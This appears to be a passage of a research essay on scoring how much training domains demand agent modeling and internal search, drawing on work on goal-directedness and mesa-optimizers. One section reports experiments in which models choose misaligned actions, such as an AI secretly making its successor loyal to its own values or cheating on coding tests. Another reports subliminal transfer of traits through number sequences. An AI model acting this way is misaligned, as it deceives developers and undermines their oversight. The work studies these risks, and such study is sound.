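Training a special model may not be necessary. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *The Curious Case of Control*, tested general language models on questions about volition and changes of state. Some did surprisingly well, although results varied between models, and all of them were far weaker than current models. The easiest way to build a classifier today is probably to give a strong language model the inclusion rule and some examples, then measure its errors against human labels in each domain.

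### Whether the share predicts how a model behaves

Measuring the description share is of little use to a developer unless the share is related to how a trained model turns out. The nearest causal evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a language model behave badly. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the amount and kind of text about AI.

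The researchers then described a situation to each model, told it that it was an AI and gave it two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The first type of question came from articles and podcasts, and the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios. The second type came from a textbook, and no synthetic documents covered its scenarios.

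| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% synthetic documents on misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% synthetic documents on aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering out the 9.30% of documents on the blocklist helped, but adding text about well-behaved AI helped much more. The last two models were trained on the same amount of text about AI but differed by 42 percentage points on the article questions, so the content of that text mattered more than its share of the training data. A developer who knew only the share would have expected the last model to do worse than the unfiltered one.

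Comparing filtering documents out with adding them isn't entirely fair, because the added documents were written to match the test scenarios and the removed ones were ordinary web pages. The improvement on the textbook questions suggests that the model learned more than the answers to specific scenarios. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs with different random seeds, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

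A later test on a more capable system found weaker effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI, another on 230,000 of those about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

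On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On most tests with realistic conversations, the copies trained on documents about aligned AI and about misaligned AI behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests where the model had to carry out tasks, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores were indistinguishable. The effect thus faded as the tests became less like the training documents. OpenAI called the results preliminary and noted that 340 million tokens of such documents may have been too few. The company also added the documents after pretraining, while Tice and colleagues had mixed them in throughout.

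Neither study shows that training a model on descriptions of agents makes it more likely to become an agent. Both changed only the text about AI, so their results may not apply to text about wolves or firms. Tice and colleagues measured which action a model picked from a list. OpenAI also observed what its model did in coding tasks, but neither group looked for an optimizer inside the network. The models' behavior doesn't settle whether they contain an optimizer, because a model with one could choose the aligned action every time, and a model without one could choose the misaligned action by repeating a pattern it learned in training.

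### Text that agents produce without describing any

The main objection to the description share is that it covers only one of the ways agents enter data. A text that describes no agents can still carry traces of the agent that produced it. The clearest demonstration is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered and Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) investigated further in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*.

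In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for an animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the animal and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student showed the same preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that such numbers can also make related traits more likely. In an experiment with 30 color preferences, the effect was strongest among similar colors.

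Cloud and colleagues found that the preference transferred only when the teacher and student shared a base model. They saw no transfer between models that started from different random weights. Their theoretical explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs on any subject pulls all its weights towards the other's, including those responsible for the preference.

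Tang and colleagues have since shown that a shared base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. They tested many combinations of small language models and compared each student with controls that had learned from a teacher without the preference. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students in one model family beat every control, and those students' median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The contrast was smaller in a second family, with median gains of 9.6 and 2.5 points. Some transfer occurred even between the two families, which have different architectures.

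They also looked for what carries the preference. They counted how often the teacher began a sequence with each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These random sequences still passed on 40 to 92% of the preference in one family of models and 5 to 36% in the other. So part of the signal can come from how common each number is across the whole dataset. No classifier that reads one sentence or document at a time could detect this, and the description share of these sequences is zero.

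Liking bears is very different from planning to achieve a goal, and nobody has shown that one model can pass an optimizer to another through number sequences. But the result matters for scientific data that AI systems write. A large collection of formal proofs from a language model may mention no agents and still pass on some of that model's traits, especially to a student built from the same base model. The geometry theorems that Trinh and colleagues generated don't carry this risk, because they came from a program that follows fixed rules of deduction and has no preferences to pass on.

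Subliminal learning is weaker evidence for text written by people, since human authors don't share a base model with the model being trained. They influence it through ordinary writing choices. A sensible precaution is to publish the description share with a record of who or what produced the data, naming any model involved.

### Data without sentences

The description share is undefined for data that isn't text. Of the nine reference datasets, only the mathematics papers and the conversations are mainly prose. Fluid simulations, crystal structures, protein and virus sequences, and animal tracks contain no sentences for a classifier to read. People can read the symbols in formal proofs and chess records, but a chess move such as "Nf3" (knight to f3) contains no explicit description of what the player wants.

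Assigning shares to these datasets by hand would only restate what the researcher already believed about them. For example, a researcher might give the fluids 0% and the animal tracks 100%, because every entry in the tracks records where an animal went. A migrating bird and a sedated one drifting on a raft would then both get 100%, although goals help to predict only the first. The problem is worse for chess, which is supposed to be a positive control. A classifier trained on prose would find almost no descriptions of agents in the game records, even though the two players are trying to defeat each other on every move.

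## Measuring how much assuming a goal improves prediction

The goal-prediction gain is the information a forecaster saves by using models that assume a goal instead of models that don't. Unlike the description share, it works on data without sentences, because it requires only behavior to predict, such as chess moves or an animal's positions.

### The intentional stance

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, an opponent uses the laws of physics to trace what happens in the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too much calculation. From the design stance, the opponent reads the program and assumes that the machine will run it correctly. From the intentional stance, the opponent assumes that the computer wants to win and predicts that it will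 make the most rational move given the information it has. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, which left only the intentional stance.

People use the same strategy on animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, an observer can predict which way it will go without having studied mice in mazes.

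The strategy works on almost anything. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett recalls an electrician who explained how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning looks for the best route to the ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one. If any useful prediction were enough, lightning would be an agent. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes a stricter test from Dennett, which is whether the intentional stance predicts a system more efficiently than the alternatives. The result then depends on who is predicting. The chess computer's opponent does best by assuming that it wants to win, while an engineer repairing it does better with a circuit diagram.

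### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a score. They consider a system that receives inputs x and produces outputs y. A "device" is a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, and an agent is a goal together with the actions that serve it. An observer doesn't know in advance which rule or goal is the right one, so each side of the comparison averages over many:

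M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u π_u(y | x)

Here d(y | x) is the probability that device d would produce the observed outputs, and π_u(y | x) is the probability that a roughly rational agent with goal u would. The weights w are the observer's initial confidence in each device or goal. They add up to 1 across the devices and, separately, across the goals.

The cost of a description is −ln M, in nats, so a description that made the behavior likely has a low cost. If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

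P(agent | data) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The gain from assuming a goal is the code length of the system's behavior under the device model minus its code length under the agent model. This difference equals the log odds that the system is an agent.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Their devices respond only to the triangle's last move and what is in front of it, which makes 24 possible contexts. The device side learns a habit for each context by counting. If the triangle has been in a context n times before and made a particular move k of those times, that move gets a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4). A move starts at 25% and reaches 11/14, or about 79%, after ten identical responses in the same context.

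The agent model has four possible goals, one for each balloon, and computes the best moves towards each from every square. An agent makes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and a worse one with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε. If there is only one best move at each step and the triangle always makes it, the total log loss over T steps is at most ln(T + 1) + ln 4, where the ln 4 is there because the balloon isn't known in advance. For twenty perfect steps, this is about 4.4 nats, compared with 27.7 for guessing randomly among the four moves.

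| Behavior | Cost as a device (nats) | Cost as an agent (nats) | Gain from assuming a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 6.85 |
| Wanders to a balloon in 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | 11.49 |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | −19.47 |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | −25.46 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | −2.47 |

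A gain of 6.85 nats means odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle on the direct path is an agent. The wandering triangle took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, but it also looks like an agent because it was unlikely to reach the balloon by accident. For the triangle running in circles, assuming a goal gives worse predictions than guessing, which would have a loss of 34.7 nats.

The random triangle matters most for scoring scientific domains because it shows that the score doesn't rise just because something is hard to predict. Both descriptions take slightly more than the 138.6 nats of pure guessing, so the gain is close to zero.

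The wall-following result is less convincing. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might describe this triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but answer that a simple reflex explains its path. However, all four goals in the experiment were balloons, so the experiment did not compare the reflex with a goal of avoiding walls.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a related score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Orseau and colleagues treat all mistakes alike, but MEG assumes that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. For a single decision d in situation s, the predicted probability is

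π_β(d | s) = exp(βU(d, s)) / Σ_d′ exp(βU(d′, s))

where U(d, s) is the expected utility of the decision. Researchers call this a soft-optimal policy. The parameter β represents how rational the system is: at zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always makes the best choice. Among all policies that achieve the same average utility, this one is the most random, so it builds in no other assumptions about the behavior. MEG is the average log-probability of the system's decisions under the best-fitting β, minus the average log-probability from guessing.

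Suppose a mouse can go left or right and smells which side the cheese is on. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is β = ln 2, because 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Predicting each side with probability ½ gives ln ½, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, since β can be negative.

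Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, and a system always scores zero for outcomes it can't influence. An easier goal yields a lower score, because reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. MacDermott and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal region in a windy grid with a cliff, and the score for that goal fell as they enlarged the region from one square to four.

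If the goal is unknown, a researcher can search a family of utility functions, such as those a neural network can represent, and use whichever predicts the behavior best. In the cliff experiment, this second score stayed high even for large regions. The agents always went to the nearest part of the region, so an observer could predict them well by assuming they cared only about those few squares.

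MEG compares a goal's predictions with chance, so without some changes it is a poor measure of agent modeling. Suppose the mouse finds the cheese in all of 100 trials, 50 on each side. A device that learns the mouse's response to each smell separately, by the same kind of counting as in the grid, has a total log loss of 2 ln 51, or 7.86 nats. An agent model whose only goal is the cheese has a total log loss of ln 101, or 4.62 nats. Assuming the goal therefore saves only about 0.03 nats per choice, even though the mouse has a MEG of 0.69, because a table with two entries predicts this mouse almost as well as a goal does. The goal would be much more useful if the cheese could be in any of a thousand places, because the device would have to learn a response to each one.

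### Averaging over a dataset

Both scores apply to single systems. The following extension to whole datasets is a proposal. If L is the total cost in nats of predicting a dataset of N moves, letters or words, the goal-prediction gain is

G = (L_device − L_goal) / (N ln 2)

in bits per symbol. By this formula, the wandering triangle has a gain of 0.25 bits per step, the random one −0.04 and the circling one −1.12.

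Averaging the gain over a mixed dataset can hide the agents in it. The wandering and circling triangles together have a gain of 11.49 − 19.47, or about −8 nats, although one of them is clearly heading for a balloon. To fix this, the goal-based side could be an equal mixture of agents and devices, so that it can fall back on a device for any path. For each path, the mixture's log-likelihood is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, below that of the better of the two. The two triangles then have a combined gain of about 10.1 nats over 91 steps, or 0.16 bits per step.

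The gain doesn't depend on the units of measurement. Switching a bird's position from meters to kilometers changes the prediction loss of both descriptions by the same amount, so the difference stays the same. For discrete data such as chess moves, a researcher could also report the gain as a fraction of the device description's loss, to make it easier to compare across domains. This fraction would be meaningless for the bird, because the loss for a continuous quantity depends on its units.

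A domain's agent-modeling demand depends on the target accuracy as well as the gain. If the goal-free models already reach the target, the demand is zero, even if assuming a goal would improve the predictions further.

To use MEG, a researcher must also be able to run other policies in the same environment, so a fixed set of recordings isn't enough. This is easy in chess, but nobody can rerun a bird's migration with a different policy controlling the bird. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's choices affect a later outcome only through some earlier state, the system appears at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. Evidence of a goal for next week should therefore already be visible tomorrow, so the record can be short.

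For conversation, the researcher also has to choose outcomes other than the words themselves. With a flexible enough family of utility functions, any predictable system has the highest possible MEG with respect to its own actions, because some function in the family rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think researchers would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. In a negotiation, the agreed price would be a better outcome to use.

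### Physical laws that look like goals

Physicists often write the laws of physics as if nature were optimizing something, even though physics is supposed to be the easy case. For example, light travels between two points by the path that takes the least time. *Physics Successfully Implements Lagrange Multiplier Optimization* (2020) uses this example to introduce the more general principle of least action. Physicists calculate the action of an entire path by adding up kinetic energy minus potential energy at each moment. Over short enough stretches, a thrown ball follows the path with the least action. *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015) notes that the system seems to "choose" this path over the others, and philosophers have long argued about whether the principle attributes a purpose to nature.

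This is a harder case than one that Orseau and colleagues discuss. They point out that "the stone wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a falling stone follows a parabola. The goal-based description "the stone minimizes its action" does explain it, and predicts the path exactly.

But Newton's laws make the same predictions as the principle of least action. *A Sharper Image* (2020) recounts that Richard Feynman showed one can formulate gravity in terms of forces, local fields or least action, and that the three versions are almost mathematically equivalent. If two descriptions predict the data equally well, assuming a goal can help only by making the description shorter.

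There is little reason to expect that the apparent goal in least action improves prediction. *Between Laws and Models* explains that the Lagrangian approach, which builds on least action, can describe an arbitrarily complicated system with a single main function. But the Hamiltonian approach also needs only one, and its equations calculate each moment from the one before without comparing whole paths. So the apparent goal isn't the reason a single function is enough. Least action also requires both the start and the endpoint of the path, and a forecaster predicting the next snapshot of a fluid doesn't know the endpoint.

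Physics should therefore have a gain near zero, but only if the goal-free models are good enough. A least-action model of a pendulum would easily predict better than a crude table of habits like the one in the grid experiment, and the pendulum would then look like an agent. The goal-free models should include the field's best equations, or a neural network trained directly on the prediction task.

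### Evolved sequences with no agent present

Evolution is more likely to mislead the measure, because in some conditions its results have the same mathematical form as a soft-optimal policy. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, showed that certain models of evolution behave exactly like systems in thermodynamics. When mutations are rare, each one either spreads through the whole population or disappears. Selection favors fitter genotypes, but chance (which biologists call drift) sometimes lets a worse one take over. In the long run, the probability of finding the population with genotype g is

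p(g) = exp(2NₑF(g)) / Z

where F(g) is the logarithm of fitness, Nₑ is the effective size of the population and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor of 2Nₑ comes from a standard model that Kinney (2026), in *Mount Fuji's stubby peak*, describes. Log fitness is in the position of utility, and 2Nₑ is in the position of the rationality parameter β. At zero all sequences are equally likely, and at high values almost every population has one of the fittest.

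Suppose that two versions of a gene differ in log fitness by 0.00069 and the effective population is 1,000. The odds in favor of the fitter version are exp(1.39), or 4 to 1, so a population will have it 80% of the time. Assuming that the gene "wants" to be fit improves prediction by 0.19 nats over guessing, the same as assuming that a mouse wants cheese when the mouse finds it 80% of the time. In a population ten times as large, the odds rise to about a million to one and the improvement approaches 0.69 nats. This is because drift interferes less in the larger population, not because the gene is better at planning.

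This fits Dennett's 1971 argument that natural selection would justify taking the intentional stance towards creatures on an unfamiliar planet, since selection gives organisms responses that usually suit their needs. But a gene sequence, unlike a creature, has no perceptions to respond to. A high score for protein sequences would be a false positive if agents must, by definition, pursue goals based on what they observe.

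A better baseline removes part of this problem. *Evolution of new regulatory functions on biophysically realistic fitness landscapes* writes the long-run distribution as P₀(g) exp(2NF(g)), up to a constant, where P₀ is the distribution that mutation and drift would produce without selection. If mutation alone made one version of a gene four times as common as the other, a comparison with random guessing would again give 0.19 nats, although neither version was fitter. *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution* points out that a trait can also be common because many different sequences produce it. Comparing the goal's predictions with those of P₀ removes both effects.

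A goal-free model can also capture much of the effect of selection itself by counting how often each amino acid appears at each position in related proteins, without any information about why some are common. The gain over such a model should be much smaller, though it might not vanish if the goal-based model used laboratory fitness measurements and the counts came from only a few sequences.

The match between evolution and rational choice is also less exact outside simple models. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* compares Sella and Hirsh's model to an ideal gas because the model ignores interactions between mutations. Rao and Leibler (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics, evolutionary forces, and robustness*, showed that fitness alone can't account for some evolutionary forces. A forecaster who treated fitness as the only goal would therefore mispredict some real populations.

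Viruses that evade immunity look even more like agents, because the best mutation depends on which antibodies people already have. The rest of this paragraph is an inference from the mathematics of selection, not a result from these papers. Suppose that 10% of infections come from a new variant that spreads twice as fast as the old one because it escapes existing antibodies. After one round of infection, its share is 0.2/(0.9 + 0.2), or 18%, and after another it is 31%. In general, a variant's next share is proportional to its present share times exp(F), where F is the log of its growth rate. This is again a soft-optimal policy, with the present shares as its baseline. As people become immune to the new variant, its F falls and another variant takes over, so the virus appears to respond to changes in people's immunity.

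An epidemiologist can make the same forecast with a growth equation and data on immunity. If the goal-free model includes that equation, the gain from assuming that the virus wants to escape should be close to zero. If it includes only the history of past variants, the gain could be large. The fitness data also have to come from the right setting. *Exploring the Complexity of the HIV-1 Fitness Landscape* (Kouyos, Leventhal and colleagues, 2012) based its models on how well HIV replicates in the laboratory, where there are no immune systems to evade. It also found that evolution on these landscapes depends heavily on where it starts, so a real viral population may be far from the long-run distribution.

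The ability to plan several steps ahead might help distinguish agents from selection. Selection favors whatever spreads now, whereas a chess player can sacrifice a queen to deliver checkmate three moves later. A researcher could run the goal-based models with a one-step horizon and then a longer one, and count only the extra gain in prediction from the longer horizon as evidence of planning. But drift could look like planning, because it can carry a population through a less fit stage that happens to lead somewhere better. And an agent that makes only immediate choices, like the mouse with the cheese, would score zero.

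### How the choice of models can reverse the result

The measured gain depends as much on the choice of goal-based models as on the choice of goal-free ones. In another of the grid experiments by Orseau and colleagues, the triangle seems to head for one balloon and then turns towards another. The device description takes 64.49 nats. Agent models that must keep one goal throughout take 92.14 nats, so the triangle looks like a device. Agent models that allow the goal to change take only 30.30 nats, so the triangle looks like an agent. Allowing goal changes moves the gain from about −28 nats to +34 for the same path.

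Allowing changes of goal is reasonable, since people change their minds. Orseau and colleagues also penalize these changes, by giving a switch at step t a probability of only 1/(t + 1). Without such penalties, a researcher could make the goals flexible enough to fit anything, even the weather. *Math for AI safety* (2026) converts a probability distribution into a utility function by taking the logarithm of each probability. If it rains on 20% of days, the weather has a utility of ln 0.2 for rain and ln 0.8 for no rain, and a soft-optimal policy with β = 1 then makes it rain on exactly 20% of days. The weather now has a "preference" for staying dry, but the researcher had to know how often it rains to work this out, so the preference doesn't improve the forecast.

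A goal can also be too weak to predict anything. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) observes that everything counts as an agent if constant utility functions are allowed, because a constant utility, such as zero reward, is consistent with any behavior. The prediction score handles this case correctly because a constant utility makes all actions equally likely, so it predicts no better than guessing.

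Including every possible model and giving shorter ones more weight avoids arbitrary choices, but it also makes the average gain disappear. Under such a universal prior, each computer program that is ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ). The devices now include programs that contain a planner, a procedure that works out the best actions for a given goal. If the planner is c bits long, a device can imitate an agent with any goal by adding c bits to the description of that goal. The devices therefore need at most about c more bits than the agents in total, however much data there is. If c were 10,000 bits, the gain on a billion chess moves could be at most 0.00001 bits per move.

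Conversely, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how to describe any behavior as the pursuit of a goal at little extra length. They define a reward of 1 for whatever the system does in each situation and 0 for everything else, then add a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The shortest descriptions with and without a goal therefore differ in length by at most a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that such constants depend on the programming language and can be arbitrarily large.

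Under a universal prior, a domain that requires agent modeling could still show an average gain of zero, because the winning goal-free model, or device, might itself contain a planner. The measure is informative only when the goal-free models are too limited to contain one. Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. However, if the time agent models spend planning isn't counted, everything may start to look like an agent, so they compensate by penalizing long goals twice as heavily. For a dataset score, it would be simpler to give both kinds of model the same limits on size, training data and computing time, and to include planning in the computing time.

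Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a score that doesn't use goals. It is the information that a system's state and action share with its next state, divided by the sum of the uncertainties in all three. They report 0.48 for a simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions, and 0.33 for trained agents controlling a simulated running robot. They interpret the lower number as a sign of agency, but a system without agency could score the same. If state, action and next state are equally uncertain, and the first two fully determine the third, the score is exactly one third, even if a random number generator picks the actions. The researcher also has to decide which variables are actions, so leaving out goals doesn't remove the need for judgment.

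### Whether goal-directedness is an objective property

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of this kind can be objective. Some of its examples are directed at MEG. If the grid has no cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so nobody can distinguish seeking cheese from wandering at random. The same is true if every route leads into a black hole. MEG is zero in the grid with no cheese, but the paper argues that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviors are technically equally goal-directed.

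This is a problem for anyone trying to infer the mouse's goal. It matters less for scoring a domain, because knowing that the mouse wants cheese would not improve a forecaster's predictions in that grid.

They also ask what exactly the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might be content to claim the cheese now and eat it later. All of these goals can lead to the same path. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that an observer can in principle identify a goal from behavior, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent acts optimally and that the observer can test it in new environments. The goal-prediction gain avoids some of this difficulty because it averages over many possible goals, so the researcher doesn't have to identify the right one but still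 has to decide which ones to include.

The example with two mice illustrates a more serious problem for domain scores. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other does. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. MEG assumes a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. Game theory can handle several agents, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Goal-based models are therefore likely to be worst at predicting markets and negotiations, where agents think about each other the most, and the gain would underestimate how much agent modeling those domains demand. Chess is an exception, since programmers have spent decades building engines that choose good moves against an opponent.

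Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it, and they recommend studying agents in realistic simulations instead. Their conclusion partly matches earlier work, since Dennett made the intentional stance relative to a predictor from the start, and Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative. Rajcic and Søgaard are also open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the tools only where they fit.

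A relative measure is enough for a developer choosing training data if the researcher repeats the comparison with several reasonable choices of goal-free model, goal and computing budget. If chess scores above fluids in every comparison, the developer can rely on that ranking without settling whether a chess program really wants to win. If virus sequences drop from near the top to near the bottom when the researcher adds a growth equation to the goal-free model, the developer should treat their rank as unknown.

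## Judging whether the best predictor must contain an optimizer

The goal-prediction gain depends only on behavior, so a developer can't use it to determine what mechanisms a trained network will contain. A more direct approach is to work out in theory whether the best possible predictor of a domain must contain an optimizer. If it must, developers who seek higher accuracy in that domain may eventually get a mesa-optimizer. But "best" can mean at least four things, and the answer can differ for each.

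### Four meanings of "best"

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show the differences. Suppose the task is to predict the moves of a program that never makes a mistake.

With unlimited memory and computing power, the best predictor is the most accurate one, and many programs tie for most accurate. One of them is a table that lists the right move for every position in the game, of which there are fewer than 6,000. Looking up an entry involves no search, and in principle a table could cover any domain with a finite number of possible inputs. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model that learns the correct output for each input separately will never be a mesa-optimizer. In this sense, the best predictor never has to contain an optimizer, although it might.

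If "best" means the shortest program that gets the answers right, the best predictor probably contains an optimizer. A program that plays out every possible continuation and picks the best one needs little more than the rules of the game, while the table needs thousands of entries. But a program's length doesn't reflect how long it takes to run. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, gives the extreme example of bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different numbers.

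We could also define the best predictor as the circuit with the fewest logic gates. A short program can repeat one instruction a million times, but a circuit without loops needs new gates for each repetition, so playing out every continuation of a game takes many gates. For tic-tac-toe, a few rules such as "complete a line if you can" would probably take fewer.

Finally, "best" could mean the most accurate predictor that gradient descent finds. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, changes the network's parameters in small steps that reduce the error. A network trained on tic-tac-toe might memorize positions, learn rules or do some of both. This meaning matters most to developers because it describes the model they will actually have, but it is the hardest to analyze.

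### Agents without search, and search without agents

Whichever meaning a researcher chooses, a domain that requires search doesn't necessarily involve agents. A domain with agents may also not require search, as the game of Nim shows. Two players take turns removing objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. To find the best move, a player adds the pile sizes in binary without carrying, which gives their "nim-sum", and then moves so that the nim-sum becomes zero. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary, so their nim-sum is 010, or 2. The only winning move is to reduce the pile of 3 to 1. Anyone who knows this formula can predict an optimal player's move without considering alternatives.

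The predictor may still have to model the player's goal. In a variant of Nim, whoever takes the last object loses. With piles of 2 and 1, a player who wants the last object leaves 1 and 1, while a player who wants to avoid it removes the whole pile of 2. If a dataset contains both kinds of player, the predictor has to infer each player's goal from earlier moves. This inference is agent modeling, but it doesn't require searching through possible games.

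Protein folding shows the opposite combination, a hard optimization problem in which nothing has goals. In a simplified model, a protein is a chain of beads on a grid, and some of the beads repel water. The lowest-energy fold is the one with the most contacts between water-repelling beads. A chain of 20 beads can lie on a square grid in about 335 million ways, and each extra bead multiplies that number by about 2.7. Finding the best fold is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every chain would also solve many other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

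| | Little search needed | Much search needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents in the data** | Moves of an optimal Nim player | Moves of a strong chess program |
| **No agents in the data** | Planetary orbits | Lowest-energy folds of chains on a grid |

A domain therefore needs separate scores for agent-modeling demand and search demand. Like agent modeling, the amount of search depends on the dataset and the task. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and a dataset of natural proteins may be much easier than one of random chains because evolution has favored sequences that fold reliably. The task matters too, since predicting a crystal's energy from the positions of its atoms requires no search, but predicting which arrangement of those atoms has the lowest energy usually does.

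Hubinger doubted that modeling and optimizing can be cleanly separated. A model of the world that can answer "what is the best action for this agent in this state?" probably has to run some kind of optimization. Nim is a counterexample because a formula gives the best move, but Nim is unusual, and nobody knows a comparable formula for chess. Hubinger's doubt therefore applies most strongly to domains that have both agents and a need for search, where a developer can't expect to model the agents well without the machinery for optimizing.

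### What makes training more likely to produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues expected variety in the training tasks to favor mesa-optimizers, and they illustrated this with a toy model. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of options still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend. It can use them to tune the network's responses directly, but then it has to divide them among N different situations. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building an internal search that contributes x bits in every situation. The total for each situation is

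(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best choice is x = 1, so the search contributes one bit and tuning almost 5,000. With 100 situations, the search contributes 50 bits and tuning 75. With 200 or more, the whole budget goes into the search.

The model assumes that every situation needs a completely different response, which Hubinger and colleagues admit is a simplification. This matters a lot for science, because a million fluid simulations may look very different but all follow the same equations, so N could be close to 1. Random mazes, by contrast, share almost nothing except the rules for moving through them. A large and varied dataset is therefore not enough to create search demand.

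The training method also matters, so the same dataset could produce a mesa-optimizer under one method and not under another. Hubinger and colleagues expected a preference for short programs to encourage search and a penalty on running time to discourage it. A network that can store intermediate results has more time to search. But gradient descent may never reach a search algorithm if most of the algorithm has to be in place before any of it improves the predictions.

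Vendrov argues that today's methods don't favor search. People like short programs because they are easy to write, and with no limit on computing time, the shortest solution usually involves a search. Gradient descent, by contrast, has to find solutions that fit within a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov gives the example of a network limited to 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. If the network uses some of that computation to compare options, it has less left to produce a good first answer. The result may be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" rather than a search.

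Vendrov makes an exception for domains with few regularities, such as random mazes, where no shortcut exists and search takes little extra computation. By this reasoning, a predictor of fluids would gain little from search, while a predictor of the best folds for random chains might need it. Human conversation is harder to classify because it has many regularities but also involves people who plan.

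Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". Vendrov means a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best one. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that this describes only the crudest kind of search. He defines search as any general method that can take a problem from a broad class and return a solution. He argues that skilled human problem-solvers spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies, not on listing candidates. A network could therefore do a lot of search in Wentworth's sense and very little in Vendrov's. A researcher who claims that a domain requires search should state which definition applies.

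### Whether the smallest circuit could hide a goal of its own

A search for the best fold of a protein is less worrying than a process that predicts well only because doing so serves some other goal. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called such a process a "daemon", and in *Open question* (2018) he asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be one. He suspected not, because if a daemon has to reason about whether to predict well, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and use the answer "yes", with no way to switch to a different answer later.

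This intuition is hard to prove because "daemon" has no precise definition and the circuit's calculations could be so entangled that no efficient procedure could extract the useful part. Christiano thought the question had little direct importance because realistic training methods favor simplicity as well as small circuits, but he hoped that answering it would produce useful concepts for harder cases.

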